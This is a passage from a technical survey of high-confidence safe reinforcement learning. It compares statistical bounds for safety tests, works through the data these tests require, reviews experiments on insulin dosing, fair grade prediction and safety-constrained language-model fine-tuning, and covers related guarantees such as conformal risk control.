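These results make Student's t look cautious, but they concern lower bounds. For an upper bound on a rare harm, the skew has the opposite effect. If a policy causes no harm in 20 episodes, the sample variance is zero and Student's t gives an upper bound of exactly 0%. The bootstrap does the same, because every resample is also free of harm. A policy with a true risk of 1.2% causes no harm in 20 episodes 79% of the time, so it would pass a 1% ceiling at least that often, although δ = 0.05 allows only 5%.

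For harms that either occur or do not, the exact binomial bound avoids this problem. If k of n episodes were harmful, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer harmful episodes if the true risk is p. This bound needs no approximation, only independent episodes with the same probability of harm. It does not work with importance weights, because a weighted cost is no longer 0 or 1.

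### A safety test with 1,000 episodes

In this example, the ceiling is 1%, δ = 0.05, and the 1,000 held-out episodes come from the candidate itself. Four of them are harmful, so the estimated risk is 0.4%. The table shows what each bound gives for these data. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true risk just above 1% would pass, which should be no more than 5%.

| Bound | Upper bound after 4 harmful events | Most events with which a candidate passes | Chance that a policy just above the ceiling passes |
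|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.3% | Fails even with 0 | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.8% | 0 | Below 0.01% |
| Exact binomial | 0.91% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Student's t | 0.73% | 5 | 6.6% |

The candidate passes with the exact binomial bound but fails with Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound would be 3.9% even after a perfect record, so no policy could pass with it. The truncated bound has no separate row because there are no large weights to truncate, which makes it the same as the empirical Bernstein bound.

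With a fifth harmful event, the exact binomial bound rises to 1.05% and the candidate fails, although its estimated risk is only half the ceiling. If the test passed candidates with five events, a policy with risk just above the ceiling would pass 6.6% of the time. The test based on Student's t does pass them, so its error rate can exceed the 5% that the user allowed. The excess is small here, but a user who chose δ = 0.05 because safety was critical should prefer the exact bound, which is just as easy to compute.

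Good policies often fail this test too. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% causes five harmful events on average and passes only about 44% of the time. One with a true risk of 0.2% passes about 95% of the time. δ does not limit how often the algorithm rejects a good policy.

### Updating the policy repeatedly

The policy improvement paper offers an algorithm, Daedalus, for users who want to keep improving a policy as more data comes in. Daedalus keeps a list of policies that have passed, which at first contains only the initial policy. In each round, it takes the policy on the list with the highest predicted return and runs it for a fixed number of episodes. It adds one fifth of the episodes to the search set and the rest to the held-out set, then picks and tests a new candidate. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties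 the held-out set.

Daedalus has to empty the held-out set because the old episodes helped determine which policy runs next. They therefore influence the search data it will collect and the candidates it will pick, so a later test on the same episodes would not be independent. But after each successful update, testing starts again with little data. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps the old episodes. They argue that the influence of these episodes is small and that the caution built into their exact bound far outweighs it. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. Even with the exact bound, the guarantee for Daedalus2 strictly holds only until the first change of policy.

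The risk of accepting a bad policy also adds up over the rounds, with a probability of up to δ in each. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, which his dissertation had already given. The kδ bound follows from Boole's inequality, which holds whether or not the rounds are independent.

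With δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, the printed formula gives 10%, while the corrected one gives 100%, which is no guarantee. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 64%. Thomas notes that nobody has shown whether this lower figure holds for Daedalus, because its rounds share the search set.

A user who wants an overall limit of 5% over 20 updates can set δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each one. A candidate without any harmful events then needs 597 held-out episodes instead of 299 to pass a 1% ceiling. The number of episodes only about doubles, even though δ is twenty times smaller, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. If each update uses a separate held-out set, the 20 updates need 11,940 episodes in total.

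Lowering δ to 0.0025 has a much larger effect on a candidate that does cause some harm. Such a candidate can pass the 1,000-episode test with at most one harmful event instead of four, so the policy with a true risk of 0.5% passes only 4% of the time, down from 44%.

The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to no more than 0.05. Someone who does not know how many updates there will be could use 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second and so on, though the tests soon become very hard to pass.

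Trying again after No Solution Found counts as another round and needs its own share of δ. A single test that involves two bounds must also divide δ between them. The regression algorithm in the *Science* paper limits the gap between two groups in both directions, so it tests each direction at δ/2.

### When refusing is safe

The formal definition always counts No Solution Found as acceptable. Whether it is acceptable in practice depends on what happens next.

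Refusing to return a new policy is safe if a tolerable one is already in use, because that policy stays in place. If the limit is set relative to the current policy's risk, the current policy meets it automatically. Refusing is also safe if nothing has to run. For example, a company that cannot show that its warehouse robots are safe enough can leave them switched off.

With an absolute ceiling, the policy already in use may itself be above the limit. Suppose the current policy causes harm in 2% of episodes, the ceiling is 1%, and the candidate has a true risk of 0.5%. In the 1,000-episode test, the algorithm would reject the candidate 56% of the time and keep the current policy, leaving people exposed to four times the risk. These rejections would not violate the guarantee. A smaller δ would make them more frequent.

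The guarantee also does not ensure that the algorithm will eventually return a policy. Thomas contrasts this with conservative policy iteration, a 2002 method that fixes the amount of data in advance. If the current policy is far enough from the best one, that method will improve it with high probability. But on a small navigation task, it would have needed more episodes to change the policy once than his algorithms needed to reach a nearly optimal policy.

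Sometimes a decision is needed when there is no existing policy to fall back on. A person newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes needs insulin straight away, and withholding it would be more dangerous than using a dosing rule that has not passed the test. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not be viable when a decision other than No Solution Found is necessary. The doctor would then have to choose among policies that have all failed the test, and neither the ceiling nor δ determines which to choose.

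## How much data is needed, and what the experiments found

A candidate can fail the safety test because it is too risky, or because the held-out set is too small to show that it is safe. The size needed depends on the ceiling, δ, how far the candidate's true risk lies below the ceiling, and which policy produced the data.

### Testing a policy that causes no harm

A candidate passes with the least data if it causes no harm in any held-out episode. A policy with true risk p gets through n independent episodes without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If its risk is right at the ceiling, this should happen at most a fraction δ of the time, so with p set to the ceiling:

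(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the size of the smallest possible test:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% ceiling and δ = 0.05, the right side is 298.1, which is why earlier examples used 299 episodes. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

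Lowering the ceiling increases the data needed far more than lowering δ does. Making the ceiling fifty times smaller raises the number of episodes needed from 299 to about 15,000, while making δ fifty times smaller raises it only to 688.

These figures assume the exact binomial bound. The table shows how many harmless episodes each bound requires at 95% confidence.

| Risk ceiling | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
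|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 862 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,609 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 86,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 trillion |

Making the ceiling ten times lower requires ten times as much data with the first two bounds and a hundred times as much with Hoeffding's. The amount Hoeffding's bound adds to the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

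A patient who contributes one episode a day would need at least ten months without a harmful day to meet a risk ceiling of 1%. Meeting a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 82 years, and 1 in a million about 8,200 years.

Collecting data from many people at once is quicker, but only if their episodes are independent. HSE's limit on the risk of death for members of the public is about 1 in 10,000 a year, so the rule requires about 30,000 person-years without a death. Ten thousand people living near a chemical plant accumulate that many in three years. But a single explosion could kill hundreds of them, so their risks are not independent, and three years without a death at one plant are much weaker evidence than 30,000 independent person-years would be.

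### Testing a policy that causes some harm

A test that allows no harmful events rejects many acceptable policies. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without harm. A user who expects some harm needs a larger test that tolerates a few events. The next table gives the approximate number of episodes needed for a good policy to have at least a 90% chance of passing, using a risk ceiling of 1%, δ = 0.05 and the exact binomial bound.

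| True risk of the candidate | Held-out episodes | Harmful events allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 775 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 2,550 | 17 |
| 0.8% | 19,000 | 170 |

The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the true risk approaches the ceiling. It is roughly proportional to the variance of the cost divided by the square of the gap between the true risk and the ceiling, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. A learner that takes as much risk as the ceiling allows to get a higher return therefore needs far more data to prove that it stayed under the ceiling.

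Hoeffding's inequality is expensive here too. To certify an estimated risk of 0.5% against a ceiling of 1%, it needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / 2(0.01 − 0.005)²

which is about 60,000 episodes. The exact binomial bound needs about 1,200. The fiftyfold difference comes from the variance, which is 0.25 in the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality allows for and about 0.005 for a harm that occurs in 0.5% of episodes.

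### What importance weights add

All these figures apply when the candidate policy generated the held-out episodes. If the old policy generated them, the algorithm has to reweight each episode, and the variance of the weights is usually much larger than the variance of the harm.

In the earlier dosing example, the old policy picked the high dose 25% of the time at each step. Suppose now that harm occurs in 0.5% of episodes regardless of the doses, and that the ceiling is again 1%. The table shows roughly how many episodes from the old policy are needed to bring the Student's t bound down to the ceiling, using the reversed cost scale and assuming the estimate is correct.

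| Steps per episode | New policy picks the high dose 30% of the time | New policy picks the high dose 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 140,000 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 480,000 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 515 million |
| 20 | 33,000 | 2.5 trillion |

Each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.013 for the cautious change and by 2.33 for the bold one, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The figures for long episodes are somewhat optimistic, because Student's t is unreliable when a few enormous weights dominate the average. Old data can be enough to certify a small change to a policy over many steps or a large change over one or two, but it is rarely enough to certify a large change over many steps.

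### Risks too small to test

Engineers faced this problem long before it came up for learned policies. Life-critical software, such as an airliner's flight-control software, may be required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify this by running the software and waiting for it to fail.

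A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. One failure is also weak evidence, so a tester who wants to reject only 5% of adequate systems while accepting about 1% of systems that fail ten times as often would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

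Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug that testing reveals, observing how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

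Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The true rate of joint failures might be once in 10⁷ hours, and a test lasting a hundred years would probably not reveal one. This is a reason to doubt any very low risk calculated by multiplying larger ones, because the assumption that the failures are independent is as hard to test as the final figure.

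Faster testing helps when the real system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. They see little use for this in flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more promising for a policy that makes a few decisions a day, such as an insulin calculator, because a computer can simulate thousands of days overnight. The result then depends on how well the simulator matches the patient.

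Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged the difficulty for ultra-reliable software in 1993, and that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also acknowledges it. The standard nevertheless recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level.

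The same calculation applies to automated cars. Suppose a regulator allowed one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need 60 years to cover that distance. Every change to the driving software in that time would create a new policy that strictly needs its own test.

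These limits also apply to Seldonian algorithms, because they draw their evidence from the same kind of sample. The algorithms are practical for ceilings of about 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, or for comparing two policies that differ a lot. All the main experiments test cases like these.

### Experiments with games and advertising

In the 2015 policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on three tasks. The first was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one within ten steps. The second was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The third was a simulation of online advertising based on real data from a large company. In each task, the limit was a minimum return, set at an estimate of the initial policy's return, and δ was 0.05.

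The Mountain Car experiment consisted of 100 runs of the algorithm at each of several data sizes. With 50 episodes, the version with the rigorous truncated bound never changed the policy. It could improve the policy safely with 900 episodes, or with only 400 when the search used cross-validation. The versions with Student's t and the bootstrap needed fewer episodes. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions found an optimal policy.

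They then ran Daedalus2, the variant that updates repeatedly and keeps its old test data. With the bootstrap, it could guarantee an improvement after as few as 50 episodes. After 200 episodes on Mountain Car, the versions with approximate bounds reached average returns of 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single update on the same amount of data. Thomas and colleagues explain that each improved policy collects data that are more informative about even better policies.

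On Mountain Car, every version wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, against the 5% allowed. None did so on the grid or in the advertising simulation. But the advertising result comes from only ten runs, and zero errors in ten independent runs would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

These low error rates are for a lower bound, so they provide little evidence about an upper bound on a rare harm. The experiments needed only modest amounts of data partly because there was much room for improvement, and large differences are easy to detect.

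Zorzi and colleagues set harder problems in their study of robots and unfamiliar teammates. They used three games, and their constraint required either enough agreement between the players or a high enough return. Each algorithm had to choose among a few ready-made policies using data from games that other policies had played.

| Game | Pairs of situations and actions | δ | Most recorded games | Result of their method |
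|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | Small (ten positions) | 0.15 | 2,000 | Never returned an unreliable policy |
| Two-player Blackjack | 8,192 | 0.05 | 10,000 | Began to return policies at about 5,000 games |
| Level-based foraging | Over 31,000 | 0.05 | 10,000 | Returned a reliable policy about 75% of the time at 10,000 games, using Student's t |

A baseline that picked the policy with the highest estimated return chose an unreliable one in 10% to 25% of Chain World runs, depending on the amount of data. Zorzi's method never did so in Chain World. In Blackjack, it occasionally chose an unreliable policy when it used Student's t on a very small data set, but not when it used a version of the empirical Bernstein bound.

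The study also shows that importance weighting can require a lot of data. For comparison, Zorzi and colleagues ran the same safety test with per-decision importance sampling, which weights each step's cost only by the choices made up to that step and so varies less than weighting the whole episode. In Blackjack, this version of the test returned no policy, even with 10,000 games of at most ten turns.

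Their own method does better because it also uses part of the data to learn a model of the game and of the teammates. The model predicts the new policy's results, and the weighted data only have to correct its errors. If the algorithm knows the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is wrong. A better model reduces the variance, and therefore the amount of data needed. In the two larger games, though, they also used knowledge of the game to cut off extreme estimates. This can introduce some bias, so the formal guarantee is less secure there.

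### The insulin experiment

The best-known experiment in this field is the insulin-dosing simulation in the 2019 *Science* paper. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. They simulated one adult, who ate three meals a day at random times and in random amounts.

The algorithm chose among 27 candidates, each a smaller range of settings that covered a quarter of the physician's range. The importance weights don't explode in this design, because the calculator draws its settings only once a day. In the basic version of the algorithm, the weighted estimate is the average over the days whose settings fell within the candidate's quarter. After 30 days, that is about eight days per candidate.

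With so few candidates, the algorithm did not need to split the data. It tested all of them on the same days and divided δ = 0.05 among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy. Thomas and colleagues chose a quasi-Seldonian version with Student's t because their earlier rigorous algorithms often needed a lot of data.

For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm that estimated returns the same way and chose the candidate with the best estimate. Its return already penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as an equal deviation on the high side, but the algorithm had no safety constraint. They ran both algorithms 200 times with between 5 days and a year of data.

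The standard algorithm always proposed a change, and with little data the change often made low blood sugar worse. The Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a new policy after one month and always found one with about 180 days of data. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. For any one amount of data, zero failures in 200 trials means that the true failure rate is below 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is within the 5% allowed.

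Requiring safety added little delay in this case. The standard algorithm became safe in about 95% of trials at around 75 days, which is also when the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently. A user of the standard algorithm would not have known that 75 days were enough, because its output does not distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones.

The algorithm succeeded partly because an approximate model of the patient reduced the variance of its estimates. The model was too inaccurate to choose settings directly, as the settings that scored best under it caused frequent low blood sugar in the simulated patient. Without the model, the algorithm did return some harmful policies, but still well below 5% of the time.

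Thomas and colleagues also tried other constraints, with 32 trials each. When they counted only the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because that measure is zero for most of the day and so carries less information. The failure rate stayed well below 5%, but 32 trials are too few to establish this. Even with no failures, they would only show that the rate is below 8.9%. Showing that it is below 5% takes at least 59 trials without a failure.

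These results support the claim that a Seldonian algorithm can work with a realistic amount of data, but a month of data may not be enough for other problems, because here the cost varied continuously, the limit was relative to a starting policy that included dangerous settings, and the good and bad settings differed a lot. A doctor who wanted to show that severe low blood sugar occurs on no more than 1% of days would need at least 299 days without an episode.

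The algorithm reduced low blood sugar, as the constraint required, but this increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not limit. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle, not a treatment ready for use.

### Predicting students' grades

In the same paper, Thomas and colleagues used real entrance exam scores from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict the students' average grades over their first three semesters at university. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Their Seldonian algorithm kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, at a confidence level of about 95%.

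They then predicted whether each student's average would reach 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness, with 250 trials for each amount of data. The Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint less than 5% of the time in every setting. Two existing methods for fair prediction each failed under at least one definition, often when data were scarce. In some settings with little data, staying below that 5% limit made the Seldonian algorithms less accurate or caused them to frequently return No Solution Found.

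### Language models

In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues extended the safety test to language models with High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). It uses the same kind of helpfulness and harmfulness scores as Safe RLHF and works in two stages.

In the first stage, it trains the language model to be as helpful as possible under a deliberately strict version of the limit:

average harm score + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

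Here τ is the ceiling on the expected harm score. The factor K adds a safety margin:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

where B is the number of examples in each training step, n is the number of held-out prompts, and each t is the usual multiplier from Student's t for the chosen δ. The multiples 4 and 2, which worked well in practice, offset the optimism of the search.

In the second stage, the trained model answers the held-out prompts, and the usual safety test is applied to the harm model's scores for those answers. Because the trained model generates the answers, the test needs no importance weights and therefore much less data than testing a dosing policy on old records. The main version uses Student's t, so it is quasi-Seldonian. Its guarantee covers the learned harm score rather than harm itself.

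To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times, each time on 1,000 examples drawn by resampling. They set τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test, and each model's average harm score on a large separate data set was within the limit.

Zero failures in 30 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. That is just enough to support the promised 10%; 28 trials would have been too few. But the trials resampled prompts from one collection, so their training sets overlap and they are less independent than if each had used a fresh collection.

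The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the safety test works, because the test never had to reject a candidate. The training margin probably explains this. With a hypothetical batch of 100 examples, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.56, so training pushes the average score more than half a standard deviation below the ceiling. The safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that meets the training target should pass easily. A more informative experiment would include candidates with average scores close to the ceiling, where the test has to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

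A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 examples for the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues trained the model once with each method at each of five harm limits, then checked whether its average harm score on a large held-out set was within the limit.

| Ceiling τ on the harm score | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
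| −4 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| −7 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| −9 | Above the limit | Within the limit |
| −12 | Above the limit | Within the limit |

Safe RLHF aims for the ceiling without a margin, so it is not surprising that it missed the two lowest, and so strictest, ceilings. As Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, one trial per ceiling cannot establish a failure rate for either method.

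The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model's answer more helpful in 55 cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 30. It judged the HC-RLHF model's answer more harmless in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 29. These comparisons only rank the two models' answers, so they do not measure how often either model gives a harmful one.

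## Guarantees that limit a different probability

The Seldonian guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the single policy an algorithm returns has an expected cost at or below the ceiling. Users of other methods also choose a limit and a small probability such as 0.05, but they get a different guarantee. Depending on the method, the probability accounts for variation in the data used for learning, in the outcome for the next person, or in both.

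### Every policy used while learning

A robot that learns by acting, rather than from existing records, has to run unfinished policies, which can cause harm. Researchers in safe exploration therefore look for limits that hold during learning as well as afterwards.

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) defines an algorithm as δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has an expected cost at or below the ceiling. δ therefore limits the probability that at least one policy in the whole run has an expected cost above the ceiling.

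Their algorithm, C-UCRL, applies when the engineers know how actions change the situation but not what they cost. For example, they may know how a Mars rover moves but not which ground is hazardous. C-UCRL runs a known baseline policy to collect data. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the cost of each action in each situation, and picks the most promising policy that would meet the ceiling even if every cost were as high as its bound. It runs that policy, returns to the baseline, and repeats the cycle with longer and longer runs.

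Repeated Seldonian updates each use up a share of δ. C-UCRL can continue indefinitely because its shares shrink fast enough to add up to only δ over all steps. The chance that its bounds are wrong at step t is at most 6δ/(π²t²). With δ = 0.05, this limit is about 3 in a million at step 100.

This makes the bounds wider. With two actions, one situation, a ceiling of 5% and δ = 0.05, C-UCRL would need more than 6,000 trials of an action that never causes harm before it could use that action all the time. A single test would need about 600 harmless trials with Hoeffding's inequality, or 59 with the exact binomial bound.

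### Falling back on a known safe policy

Before it has any data, a δ-safe algorithm needs a policy already known to be safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how the system behaves. They assume a rough model of the system with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that stays below the ceiling for every system within that error of the model.

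A safe policy can also serve as a fallback during an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that checks each action before taking it. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy to the end of the episode. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the safe policy.

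Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. The new policy proposes an action, and the pessimistic cost of taking it and then switching to the safe policy is 5. The total is 9, so the algorithm takes the action, which costs 2 and brings the cost so far to 6. The next proposed action would bring the pessimistic total to 10.5, so the safe policy takes over. It should add no more than 3, because the previous check already allowed for a switch at this point.

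Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER meets the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ accounts for the chance that the true system lies outside the range of models the algorithm considers plausible. The limit applies to expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can exceed it.

Readers can miss this when a paper uses the phrase "zero constraint violation". Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it for methods in which, with high probability, every policy stays within its limits on expected cost. If the limit were collisions in 5% of episodes, a car that collided in 4% would have zero violation. Their main algorithms need a policy known to be strictly below every limit, and its exact costs. If the costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them cautiously and still keep every policy within the limits. If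 the safe policy is unknown too, some policies will exceed the limits while the algorithm looks for one, but the total excess stays below a constant however long learning lasts.

A company that wants a δ-safe algorithm therefore has to show by other means that at least one policy is safe. For a car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits.

### The cost of a single outcome

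Some harms depend on the worst outcomes more than on the average. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised cost, which is the cost that actually occurs in one case:

Pr(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here C is the cost of one outcome and τ is the highest acceptable cost. Their setting is a contextual bandit, in which an algorithm makes one decision per case after seeing some information about it. For example, it might choose a drug dose from a patient's test results and then observe the benefit and the toxicity. Higher doses raise the average toxicity and also make it more variable. The algorithm allows a dose only if

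g × (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where g is the strength of the dose's effect on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, and κ is a known limit on the size of the random variation. Since c is unknown, the algorithm replaces it with an upper confidence bound. A second number, δ′, limits the probability that this bound is too low.

Suppose c is known to be 0.4, κ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5. A limit on expected cost allows the full dose, because 0.4 is below 0.5. But if the variation is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, 31% of patients like this one would have a toxicity above 0.5. With δ = 0.05, the realised-cost rule allows only 56% of the full effect. At that level, the chance of exceeding 0.5 is about 0.7%, well below the permitted 5%, because the formula must also hold for distributions other than the normal.

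Here, as in a chance constraint, δ is a risk ceiling, and δ′ corresponds to the Seldonian δ. A user who mistook this δ for the Seldonian one could set δ = 0.05 to limit failures of the learning procedure and instead accept one unsafe outcome in twenty.

A Seldonian algorithm can impose a similar limit if the user scores each outcome as 1 when toxicity exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, and caps the average score at 5%. But that average is taken over all patients, whereas Dragazis and Pacchiano's limit applies to each patient given their test results, so it holds even if the mix of patients changes. However, their method requires the user to know the dose-response curve and a bound on the random variation, and its main version assumes that toxicity depends linearly on the test results. It needs no other safe policy to start from, because a dose of zero is always allowed.

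In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the realised cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds with their method, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the expected cost. The second method's guarantee does not cover single outcomes, so these higher rates do not violate it. The experiments used synthetic data and battery records, and a thorough clinical study is left to future work.

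### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use a single number, α. Conformal risk control guarantees that the expected loss (here, the same as cost) on the next case is at most α. The expectation averages over both the next case and the calibration data, which are the cases used to choose the method's settings.

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose there are n calibration cases with losses L₁ to Lₙ, and no loss can exceed B. The method adds an imaginary next case with the worst possible loss and requires

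(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The next case comes from the same source as the others, so it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss is therefore the average of all n + 1 losses, and using B for the unseen loss can only raise that average.

If a harmful case has a loss of 1 and α is 5%, 19 harmless cases satisfy the conformal requirement, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. Showing a risk below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 harmless cases. The conformal requirement needs fewer because it accepts policies with a risk above 5% more often. A policy with a true risk of 10% causes no harm in 19 cases 13.5% of the time, while δ = 0.05 would allow at most 5%. But if a harmless fallback replaces the policy whenever it is rejected, the average risk over all calibration sets is 1.35%, because the policy is used only 13.5% of the time.

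### Conformal Policy Control

Standard conformal risk control assumes that making a setting more cautious never increases the loss. This may not hold when the setting controls a whole policy. *Conformal Policy Control* extends the method to this case. It works in four steps:

1. Run a policy whose risk is already known to be at most α, and record its actions and losses. Use part of the data to train a more ambitious policy and keep the rest for calibration.
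2. Limit how far the new policy can move away from the safe one. For each action, take the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Start with a small β, which gives the safe policy, and raise it gradually. At each value, reweight the calibration data to estimate the risk, adding an imaginary next case with the worst possible loss. Stop when the estimate exceeds α and keep the last β that passed.
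4. Run the limited policy by rejection sampling, which means drawing actions from one of the two original policies and discarding some of them at random.

In an invented example, a high dose causes harm on 12% of days and a low or medium dose on 2%. The safe policy rarely picks the high dose, while the new policy usually does.

| Cap β | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
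| 1/6 (safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 6 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 8.0% |

If 1,000 days of data from the safe policy match these rates exactly, a search with α = 5% stops at about β = 1.5. At that β, the imaginary next day raises the estimate from 4.7% to just under 5.0%. To apply the result, the algorithm can draw doses from the new policy, keep every low or medium dose and one in four high doses, and draw again whenever it discards one.

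Real data would not match the rates exactly. If many hospitals repeated this with their own 1,000 days, the average risk would be about 5%, but roughly 40% of the hospitals would get a policy above 5%. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 would have to keep that share to at most 5%. At β = 1.5, a 95% bound from Student's t would add about 1.7 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.3 for the imaginary day, so the policy would fail a 5% ceiling.

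The theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* does not quite guarantee α. It bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced with another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 5.95%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

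One experiment tested the extended form of conformal risk control on medical answers from a language model. The method removed doubtful claims, and the proportion of false claims among those that remained was at or below the target at every level tested. It kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

The other two main experiments tested whether the method could control policies. In one, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three data sets, and the method held the rate of forbidden choices to the target of 20%. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a biological design problem. Without the limit, the share of unusable proposals eventually exceeded 80%. Moderate limits, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the final results because the model wasted fewer attempts.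 These experiments suggest that the method can control exploration, but a tolerance of 20% or 60% is far above the levels that matter in safety regulation.

### Harm compared with no treatment

Another conformal method limits the chance of making a person worse off than they would have been without treatment. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, require that

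Pr(the new person is treated and the treatment harms them) ≤ α

The outcome is either good or bad, and treatment harms a person if they have a bad outcome with it but would have had a good one without it. As in the other conformal methods, the probability is taken over both the data and the new person.

This is stricter than comparing averages. If a treatment prevents a bad outcome for 30% of people and causes one for 10%, it reduces bad outcomes overall. Treating everyone would satisfy a ceiling set relative to the present policy, as in the diabetes study, but would break a 5% limit on this kind of harm.

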